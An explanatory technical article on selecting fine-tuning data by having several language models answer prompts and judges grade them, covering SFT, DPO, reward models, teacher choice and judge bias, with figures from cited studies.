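# Selecting fine-tuning data by grading and ranking responses from several language models

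## What selected response data is and how it is used in training

Selected response data is a set of answers written by language models and chosen to train a language model. A developer sends the same prompt (a question or an instruction) to several models and has another model grade every answer. The developer may then keep only the best answer, a pair with one better and one worse answer, or several answers ranked by quality.

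Selected response data is used in post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. In the earlier stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. A model that has only been pretrained tends to continue a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 and then continues with unrelated news items and calendar facts. Post-training corrects this with examples of good answers and comparisons between answers. People can supply both, but this is slow and expensive, so many developers now have models write and grade the answers.

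### Five steps from prompt to training

The developer first collects prompts. A set of models, called the candidate pool, then writes candidate responses to them, usually one per model. A judge, a model that grades or compares responses, scores each candidate, often separately on several dimensions such as truthfulness or instruction following. The developer combines these grades into one overall score, uses a selection rule to choose which responses to keep and in what role, and then trains on the result. Song (2026) argues in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that the finished model depends on the steps before training as well as on the training algorithm, because those steps determine which behaviours the algorithm can compare.

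Suppose four models answer the same prompt and a judge grades each answer from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. With invented grades, the result might look like this:

| Candidate response | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Overall score (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.25 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |

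Response A alone can serve as a reference response, an answer for the model to imitate. A and any one of the other responses form a preference pair, with A as the chosen response and the other as the rejected one. All four responses in order of score form a ranked list. The judge margin between two responses to the same prompt is the difference between their overall scores. It is 2.75 for A over D and 0.50 for A over B.

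*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Japanese and English models whose developers used two of these kinds of data. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the reference responses and then graded them on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. The developers kept only those that scored 5 out of 5 on every criterion. For the preference pairs, they drew four responses per prompt from their own model and had gpt-oss-120b score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They paired the best response with the worst if the best scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst.

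### Supervised fine-tuning on reference responses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given response. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. SFT raises the probability of the token that the reference response has in that position. For a prompt x and a reference response y of T tokens, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

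loss(SFT) = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 … T

where yₜ is the token at position t and π is the probability that the model in training gives to it, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and a token with probability 0.05 adds 3.00, so the tokens the model least expected weigh most.

This formula has no term for quality. A false sentence in the reference response counts as much as a true one, and responses B, C and D are not included. Selection is therefore the only step that controls the quality of SFT data.

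### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A preference pair carries a different kind of information, namely which of two responses is better. The older way to use it is to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r, the reward. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these numbers to comparisons:

p(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

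The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both does not change it. A reward is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

The developer fits the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, then trains the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage.

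The judge's 1-to-5 scale comes from a written grading guide, and nobody has fitted it to the outcomes of comparisons, so a judge margin can't be read as a difference in rewards. For example, response A leads D by 2.75, and σ(2.75) is 0.94, but this does not imply that A would win 94% of the time. Finding out how often the higher-scoring response is better requires checking the judge.

### Direct preference optimization

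Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is expensive, since it involves several models and fresh text generation throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal: a high average reward, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved) from a starting model π_ref, usually the model as it stood after SFT. That goal has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each response the probability

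π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it runs over every possible response. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log (π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the two Z terms cancel. Putting the model in training in the place of π_best leaves a loss that contains no reward model at all:

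loss(DPO) = −log σ( β log (π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log (π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability the model in training gives to the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the starting model, which stays frozen. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model, and σ is again the sigmoid. Training averages this loss over all pairs.

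At the start of training the two models are identical, so the expression inside σ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lowers that of the rejected one by 6. The expression becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. This expression, called the implicit margin, measures how much training has raised the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, scaled by β. As the margin grows, the weight on the pair's update falls, from 0.50 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of 1. If the model has instead shifted towards the rejected response by the same amount, the margin is −1 and the weight is 0.73.

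The loss would be just as low if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected response's by 12, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. The formula does not include the judge margin, so standard DPO treats a pair with a margin of 2.75 the same as a pair with a margin of 0.50. The margin affects training only through the developer's choice of pairs.

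Rafailov and colleagues note that their derivation of DPO also works with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings. The model treats a ranking as a series of picks, so the probability of the order A, B, C, D is the probability that A is picked first from all four, times the probability that B is picked from the remaining three, times the probability that C is picked over D. If all four responses have equal rewards, this gives 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24, which matches the 24 equally likely orders. A developer can also split a ranked list into pairs, up to six for four responses, and use ordinary DPO.

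### On-policy and off-policy responses

DPO needs only the text of the two responses, which can come from any model. Responses from the model being trained are called on-policy, because reinforcement learning calls that model the "policy", and responses from other models are called off-policy. A pool of outside models therefore yields off-policy data. The pool can include models that write much better than the one being trained, but Song describes the drawback as a shift in distribution, meaning that training effort goes into responses the model would be unlikely to write anyway.

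The original DPO recipe sampled both responses in each pair from the starting model. When the data came from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues suggested first running SFT on the chosen responses to bring the starting model closer to the data. The LLM-jp-4 developers used each model's own responses, so they had to build a separate set of pairs for each of their two model sizes. These responses are on-policy only at the start of training, because the model then changes and the stored responses stay fixed.

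In practice, the term "on-policy" is used more loosely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, counts a pair as on-policy if one of its two responses comes from the model being trained. The team mixed 19,444 such pairs with 96,911 fully off-policy pairs built from the same source of prompts. In its tests, mixes that included on-policy responses gave better average results after DPO than purely off-policy data.

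### From UltraFeedback to current open models

The common form of the procedure goes back to *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Open-source developers at the time had little preference data because human comparisons were slow and costly to collect. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and set up a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down to the much weaker Pythia-12B. Four models, drawn at random, answered each prompt. GPT-4 then graded the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for each grade and giving a reason for each score. This produced 255,864 graded responses and 340,025 pairs. The largest human-labelled dataset in their comparison had 118,263 pairs.

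Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on the average of the four grades. A later version of the dataset paired the top response with a random one of the other three, which made it suitable for DPO. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), this version was used to train Zephyr-7B-β, an early open chat model.

Tülu 3 scaled the procedure up. Four models from a newer pool answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers on the same four dimensions, and the team paired the response that had the highest mean grade with a random lower-graded one. The final mix held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller mix included 19,890 pairs made without grading. For these, GPT-4o loosened one constraint in the prompt, and a response to the loosened prompt served as the rejected one.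 *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the GPT-4o grading for the roughly 271,000 prompts cost about $10,000, or about four cents per prompt. The Tülu 3 team also rebuilt three existing preference datasets, keeping the prompts and replacing the responses and grades, and DPO worked better on the rebuilt versions than on the originals.

Open models that have since trained on such data include OLMo 2, Olmo 3, LLM-jp-4 and Apertus 1.5. OLMo 2's developers restricted the pool to permissively licensed models (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025), and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 245,898 pairs for its model. Olmo 3 relies only partly on judged pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data consists of 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, 125,000 that simply rank a large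 model's response above a small model's, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

Developers who build such data must decide how to select responses and when selection is better than using model outputs as they come. Better judges and models do not guarantee better data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that updating the procedure with a newer judge and a newer pool of models produced a worse model than the older OLMo 2 data did. The developers suspect that nearly all the responses had become good, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. They got useful pairs only after always including weaker models and using the worst response as the rejected one.

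Geng and colleagues matched Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks without grading any responses. They used the same prompts and always preferred the response of a model with 3 billion parameters to that of a sibling half its size. Whether selection is worth the effort depends partly on the training method. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on UltraFeedback pairs whose responses came from weaker models. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

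## Choosing the models that write the candidate responses

A judge can only choose among the responses written by the models in the candidate pool, so the pool limits both the quality of the best response and the largest possible judge margin. The developer decides how many models to include, how many families they come from (lines of related models from one company, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen), how many responses to draw from each model, and whether the model being trained also answers.

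### Number of models and spread of strength

UltraFeedback had four models answer each prompt, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 30 open-weight models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and had all of them answer every prompt. For about 60,000 prompts, generating the responses took an estimated 600 GPU hours, and grading them all took another 600.

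The team then tried smaller pools of models. Each time, it used the same procedure to find pairs of responses with a large expected quality gap, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. Using only the 15 largest models made the result substantially worse. Using only the 15 smallest still worked reasonably well, probably because their responses varied more in quality. Combining the five largest and five smallest gave results competitive with the full pool's, with a third as many responses.

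Responses from strong models often get nearly the same grades. One selection method that Melikidze and colleagues tested tended to pick two strong answers, with average scores of 4.86 for the chosen response and 4.58 for the rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised the model's average over four benchmarks by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random pairs from the same pool had average scores of 4.52 and 3.56, and DPO on them raised the benchmark average by 0.046. The Olmo 3 developers had the same problem when their newer pool contained almost no weak answers.

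### Samples per model and temperature

A developer can also get variety by sampling one model several times. How much the samples differ depends on the temperature T. The model computes a score z for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

If one token is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 81 times as likely at 0.5 and only three times as likely at 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the answers more varied but also leads to more mistakes. A second setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

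*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) varies both the model and the temperature. Four models write five responses per prompt: a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature 0.25, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at both 0.7 and 1.0, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 0.7, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at 0.8 as the naturally weak candidate. Melikidze and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 and added variety through the instructions, telling each model at random to focus on helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty. They dropped a fourth UltraFeedback instruction, which asked models to state their confidence, because the judge might have marked down any answer that expressed doubt.

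Taking more samples from one model seems to help less than choosing a better model to write the responses. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) drew five responses per instruction from Google's Gemma-2-9b-it at temperature 0.8 and ranked them with a reward model. A 4-billion-parameter Llama-based model trained with SFT on the best of the five had an average win rate of 13.9% on two chat benchmarks, compared with 13.8% when trained on a single sample and 12.0% when trained on the worst. In another experiment, the same Llama-based model averaged 5.7% when trained on responses from GPT-4 and 16.2% when trained on responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

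### When the label follows the model's identity

Using models of unequal strength produces wide margins between responses, but the stronger model usually wins, so knowing which model wrote each response helps predict the preference label. Cai and Li (2025) use this pattern in *Users as Annotators* to find careless human annotators. If attentive users prefer model A's answer to model B's 70% of the time, a user who clicks at random will prefer it only 50% of the time. Each user's share of votes for A therefore helps indicate how attentive they are, even without the prompts or answers.

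In training, this predictability is a risk. The model may learn to recognise the stronger writer's style instead of what makes its answers better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how large the effect is when one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Take a feature that should not matter, such as bullet points, and let p⁺ and p⁻ be the shares of the two models' responses that contain it. Someone who sees only this feature can guess the label with accuracy

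accuracy = 1/2 + |p⁺ − p⁻| / 2

If the first model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, guessing which of the two wrote an answer from whether it has bullet points is right 75% of the time. Adding prompts does not reduce this accuracy. Adding models can, because a model that often uses bullet points will then write some of the rejected responses too. Some bias toward length and formatting remains if better models really do write longer or more heavily formatted answers.

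Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a small OLMo 2 model's preference data and regenerated the responses with fixed pairs of models from the same family, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original data, which used many models and a judge. Two OLMo pairs had almost no length bias, but their responses still differed in formatting. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier using only formatting features separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another (50% is chance). DPO on the original data raised the OLMo 2 model's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while DPO on the fixed-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

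Unlike the fixed pairs, the original data used a judge, and it also drew on more models. Curci and colleagues therefore also built pairs from nine models without a judge, ranking the models by their benchmark results. They could not rank by size because size does not predict quality across model families. For example, Gemma2-2B beat Qwen1.5-4B. The nine-model data gave better averages than the fixed pairs for three of the four trained models, but the gains were much smaller than those from the judged data.

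Fixed pairs did better in other studies. Geng and colleagues matched Tülu 3 with one, and in Melikidze and colleagues' comparison, always preferring Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-0.6B gave the largest DPO gain of all the methods tested, 0.137. But the same pairs raised a reward model's benchmark score by only 0.100, while random pairs from the full pool raised it by 0.278. They also did worse with two alternatives to DPO. Because a fixed pair can work well for one model and training method and fail for another, a varied pool is the safer default.

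### Stronger models are not always better teachers

The strongest available model does not always write the best responses for SFT. Xu and colleagues generated responses to 100,000 instructions with each of 20 models from seven families, then trained five small student models on each set of responses. Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than the 27-billion-parameter version for almost all students, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was better than the 405-billion-parameter version. Students also tended to gain more from teachers in their own family. GPT-4 did worse than every open model in a direct comparison, which the team attributes to its shorter answers, since the benchmarks' judges tend to favour longer ones. GPT-4's result may therefore reflect the judges' preference for length more than the quality of its responses.

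Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, found a similar pattern on mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong, so grading doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Eleven teacher models wrote step-by-step solutions to 5,000 problems, and the team used SFT to train five base models (the students) on each teacher's solutions. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four mathematics benchmarks for six of the teachers and three of the students.

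| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 235B | 91.2 | 71.8 | 45.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 15.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 52.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 28.2 |

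The 4-billion-parameter teacher beat the 235-billion-parameter one for every student in the table. No simple rule based on size, score or family identified the best teacher.

Both teams looked for a measure that predicts a good match before training. Xu and colleagues divide the average reward of a teacher's responses by 1 + βL, where L is the student's average loss on those responses and β sets how much a poor fit counts. Across five student models, this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with the results after training. The best reward model alone reached 0.87, so including fit improved the prediction only slightly. But average reward mostly rises with model size within a family, so it can't alone explain cases where a smaller model in the same family is a better teacher.

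Yang and colleagues look for solutions that are new to the student but still close to what it might produce. For each token they compute the surprisal, −log p, and the rank, which is the token's position when the student's possible next tokens are sorted from most to least probable. They then divide the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals, and a lower result is better. A token with probability 0.10 in second place has a ratio of 2 / 2.30 = 0.87. A token with probability 0.001 in fiftieth place has a ratio of 50 / 6.91 = 7.2, which suggests that it is far from anything the student would produce. The measure's correlation with the results after training averaged 0.86 in absolute value. It needs only one pass of the student over a sample of responses, so a developer can compare teachers with little computation. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes another score, computed from the student's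 gradients (the parameter changes that the responses would cause). Students trained with teachers chosen this way did 7% better on one mathematics benchmark and 2% better on another than students trained with the best-performing teacher.

Related evidence comes from distillation on probabilities, where the student copies the teacher's probabilities for each token instead of its written text. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the largest of three Qwen3 teachers gave a 4-billion-parameter student the lowest accuracy in all three settings of one test. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) reports that making a teacher stronger can stop helping or even hurt during pretraining. In *Ministral 3* (2026), a smaller teacher gave better results in pretraining, but a more capable one gave better results in post-training. A strong teacher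 is still worth trying, as long as the developer compares it with a few smaller ones on the actual student.

### Including the model being trained

Responses from the model being trained fit it by definition, and for safety training this may matter more than quality. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of preference pairs for six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. The team then built pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts in several ways and trained with DPO. To measure safety, the team sent each trained model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and had GPT-4o grade 100 responses from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The attack success rate is the share that scored 5.

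| Chosen and rejected responses | Mean of six models | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own | 14% | 16% | 29% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 22% | 30% | 39% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 27% | 41% |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | 28% | 26% | 40% |
| GPT-4o's over the model's own | 54% | 56% | 66% |
| A larger model's over the model's own | 55% | 50% | 68% |

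A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the first, second and fourth rows. With general prompts, the same methods had nearly identical average scores on five general benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those benchmarks would not have noticed a problem.

When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, they were too easy to tell apart from the rejected ones. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier separated chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. The models had apparently learned to recognise who wrote a response, as with Curci and colleagues' fixed pairs. Wang and colleagues tried to remove the differences that revealed the writer from a similar dataset, which paired human-chosen responses with the model's own. Matching the lengths changed the attack success rate only from 51% to 49%. Removing stray formatting raised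 it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores left it at 53%. Some other difference must therefore reveal the writer, but the team did not identify it.

The evidence against mixed pools is weaker than the evidence against always preferring an outside model. All six models did better with their own responses than with either pool, but with 100 test responses, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points. On a second measure, which checks responses for refusal phrases, the 11-model pool did better than the model's own responses for five of the six models and tied for the sixth. A cautious developer could use a mixed pool for general prompts and the model's own responses for safety prompts, then test safety separately.

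### CrowdSelect: using disagreement to choose instructions

A pool can also show which prompts are worth training on. CrowdSelect, a method by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, starts from the dataset that Xu and colleagues released, in which 19 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and reward models score every answer. It computes three numbers for each instruction:

- Difficulty is the negative mean of the scores, so it is high when most models do badly.
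- Separability is the variance of the scores, so it is high when some models do well and others fail.
- Stability measures how closely the scores follow model size. It is the rank correlation between size and score within each family, averaged over five families.

For the four responses in the introductory example, with scores of 4.75, 4.25, 3.25 and 2.00, difficulty is −3.56 and separability is 1.11. CrowdSelect puts the three numbers on a common scale and adds them, giving stability double weight. It also converts each instruction into a vector that represents its meaning and groups similar instructions into 10 clusters. It then takes the same number of top-scoring instructions from each cluster, so that common topics do not displace rare ones. The highest-scoring answer to each selected instruction becomes the reference response for SFT.

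Fine-tuned on 1,000 examples chosen this way, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 7.10 out of 10 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, against 6.39 for the best earlier selection method and 6.36 for random examples. On Arena-Hard, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed opponent, it scored 85.5%, against 81.6% and 74.8%. The gains were less consistent elsewhere. For example, with the Qwen2.5-3B base model, an earlier method scored 6.82 on MT-Bench, against 6.63 for this one.

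The clustering step accounts for much of the Arena-Hard gain. Fine-tuning on random examples drawn equally from 10 clusters gave a score of 80.9%, and using 30 clusters gave 83.2%. On MT-Bench, 10 clusters raised the random result only to 6.44, so the three measures mattered more there. Li and colleagues also compared answers from the whole pool with those from one large model. The pool did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, which fits the finding that no single teacher is best for everything.

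### Cleaning the candidates and checking licences

Training on prompts that overlap with the benchmarks a developer will later use inflates the scores. Removing these prompts is called decontamination. For its SFT data, the *Apertus 1.5* team searched for n-grams (runs of consecutive words) shared with 595 benchmarks. It then checked the flagged examples by hand, because a threshold tuned for English text flags too many harmless passages of standard wording. Removing overlapping prompts before any model answers them avoids generating responses that would be discarded. Responses need a separate check because they may contain the name of the model that wrote them or of its developer. When the team found answers that named an older model, it had three other models write new ones under the Apertus name.

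Near-duplicate candidates are most likely when a developer samples one model repeatedly at a low temperature. If two responses are almost the same, the difference in their grades is mostly noise. A model trained with DPO also learns little from their shared text, because the tokens of an identical opening have the same probabilities in both responses and cancel in the loss. Before grading, a developer can compare candidates by n-gram overlap and drop one of any pair that is too similar.

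Licences can rule out a model however well it writes. Of the 30 models that Melikidze and colleagues list, 13 have the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Most of the others have licences written by their developers, and one, Cohere's Command A, has a non-commercial licence. Developers' own licences can set conditions for models trained on the outputs, and the terms of commercial services often forbid using outputs to build competing models. The conditions can differ between versions of a model and change over time, so anyone generating responses has to check the terms in force at the time. Storing the model's name and version with each response makes it possible to remove that model's responses later.

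## Training a judge and checking that it can rank strong answers

Once the pool of models has answered every prompt, a judge grades the responses. Most judges can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, but they have more trouble picking the best of several good answers. A developer can prompt an existing model to act as the judge, train a reward model, or fine-tune a model to write verdicts. Whichever they choose, they need to test it on pairs of answers as close in quality as those it will have to rank.

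### Three kinds of judge

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that receives instructions, the prompt and one or more responses, and writes a grade or names the better response. It needs no training, and the developer can change the criteria by editing the instructions. UltraFeedback used GPT-4 as its judge, and Tülu 3 used GPT-4o.

A reward model returns a score instead of text. To build one, the developer takes a language model and replaces its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with a small layer called a head, which produces the score. Scoring a response takes little compute because it needs only a single pass through the model, but the score comes with no explanation.

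Like a prompted judge, a fine-tuned generative judge writes text, usually an explanation followed by a verdict. The developer trains it on examples of judging, so it can be much smaller than a general model that judges as accurately.

In 2024, reward models were clearly better than prompted judges at ranking close pairs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how the team first had a prompted model compare two responses in both orders and kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. The team later switched to its own reward model, which gives five scores (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and was trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples. On the RewardBench pairs that are hard to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the prompted judge 54%, where guessing gives 50%. But NVIDIA also lists three GPT-4 versions at 70% to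 75% on these pairs, so much of the gap came from the choice of prompted judge.

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared judges more fairly by building every kind from the same base models and the same human preference data. It used two datasets, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and Anthropic's older HH-RLHF. The table gives overall accuracy on RewardBench (%).

| Judge | Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF |
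|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, verdict only | 68.8 | 77.4 | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| SFT, verdict only | 54.6 | 83.5 | 72.2 | 77.0 |
| SFT, reasoning and verdict | 74.8 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 79.7 |
| Reward model | 83.9 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 79.0 |
| Think-J | 84.1 | 85.3 | 81.1 | 82.0 |

Think-J is a generative judge that learns to reason before giving its verdict, partly through reinforcement learning. It beat the reward model by 0.2 to 8.0 points, although its scores are slightly inflated because each is the better result from two training methods. Plain SFT was unreliable and once made the judge much worse than prompting alone.

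Label quality also affects the choice between a reward model and Think-J. When Huang and colleagues split HH-RLHF into four groups by label quality, the reward model matched or beat Think-J on the two cleaner groups. On the two noisier groups, the reward model's accuracy fell sharply, even below chance, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable.

### Where the labels come from

Each training example for a judge needs a label, which is either a grade or a choice of the better response. A program can supply the label for mathematics and other tasks with known answers, but the developer has to ask people or a stronger model for the rest.

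Human labels are expensive and depend on what the annotators were asked. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) gives the example of teachers rating how easy a text is to understand, which does not measure how well students understand it. Labels from a stronger model, called the teacher model, are cheap and come with written explanations, but a judge trained on them can also learn the teacher model's preferences.

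Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations, then gave it pairs of responses, one from GPT-4 and one from another model. People preferred GPT-4's response in 62.8% of these pairs, and the fine-tuned judge preferred it in 75.3%. In a harder test, where GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse response in every pair, the judge was right 18.2% of the time, down from 32.2% before fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning raised its accuracy on ordinary human-labelled pairs from 57.1% to 70.0%, so a standard test would have shown only an improvement.

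The bias comes from the explanations as well as the labels. Liu and colleagues kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had chosen the same response, but the judge still preferred GPT-4's response in 75.9% of pairs. On a second training set, the same filter reduced the share from 74.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4's explanations often praise depth and extensive citations, which are typical of its own answers, and the judge learns to favor them.

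Their remedy adds a second, smaller model, called the assistant, which does not share the teacher's preference:

1. The assistant labels the same pairs. An auxiliary model trains with DPO on pairs where teacher and assistant agree, and its implicit margin (here without the factor β) then serves as a test of every label. Only examples with a margin above 5 stay in the data.
2. The assistant lists the serious flaws in both responses and rewrites the teacher's explanation to take account of them.
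3. The judge trains with SFT on the remaining labels and the new explanations.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the assistant, the judge preferred GPT-4's response in 68.7% of pairs. Its accuracy rose to 71.5% on ordinary pairs and to 39.1% on the deliberately bad GPT-4 responses, which is still worse than guessing. Accuracy on the bad responses was 27.4% with step 1 alone and 33.5% with step 2 alone, so the rewritten explanations did more to reduce the bias. A simpler precaution is to leave the teacher's own responses out of the pairs it labels.

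### Grading one response or comparing two

A judge can grade each response separately (pointwise) or read two together and pick the better one (pairwise). Pointwise grading needs one call per response. Comparing every pair of n responses in both orders takes n(n − 1) calls, which is 12 for four responses and 870 for 30. Subtracting one pointwise grade from another also gives the judge margin between two responses, whereas a pairwise verdict shows only which response the judge preferred.

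Pointwise grading is weak because the grades bunch together near the top. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges, three of them fine-tuned for the task, on 5,000 prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, chosen responses often averaged above 8, but some judges also gave the rejected ones between 7 and 8. Most responses look good when the judge has nothing to compare them to. UltraFeedback reduced this problem by having GPT-4 grade all four responses in one call.

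Pointwise grades and pairwise comparisons can also contradict each other. A judge may give response A a higher grade than response B, then prefer B when it sees both. Good pairwise accuracy therefore does not guarantee good margins between grades, so a developer who plans to use those margins should test the pointwise grades themselves.

### The training loss for each kind of judge

If the labels are comparisons, a reward model trains with the Bradley–Terry loss from the introduction. If they are grades, the usual choice is the squared error, summed over the dimensions k:

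loss(grades) = Σ (ŝₖ − sₖ)²

where sₖ is the label and ŝₖ the model's score. If people gave 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness and the model predicts 3.5 and 3.2, the loss is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

A generative judge trains with the ordinary SFT loss on its own output. For a prompt x, responses a and b, an explanation c and a verdict v, this is

loss(verdict) = −log π(c, v | x, a, b)

To train a pointwise judge, the developer removes b and replaces v with a grade. This loss treats the grade like any other token, so if the label is 5, the loss depends only on the probability the judge gives to "5". Putting the remaining probability on 4 gives the same loss as putting it on 1. Squared error, by contrast, is larger the further the predicted grade is from the label.

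The verdict may be one token after an explanation of a hundred or more, so most of the SFT loss comes from the wording of the explanation. DPO puts more weight on the decision because the chosen explanation ends in the right verdict and the rejected one ends in the wrong verdict. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests both losses on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right solution in both orders, so independent guesses would be right 25% of the time. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 38.0% when prompted, 47.7% after SFT, 69.7% after DPO and 71.1% after training on the sum of the two losses. The sum was also best for two 8-billion-parameter models.

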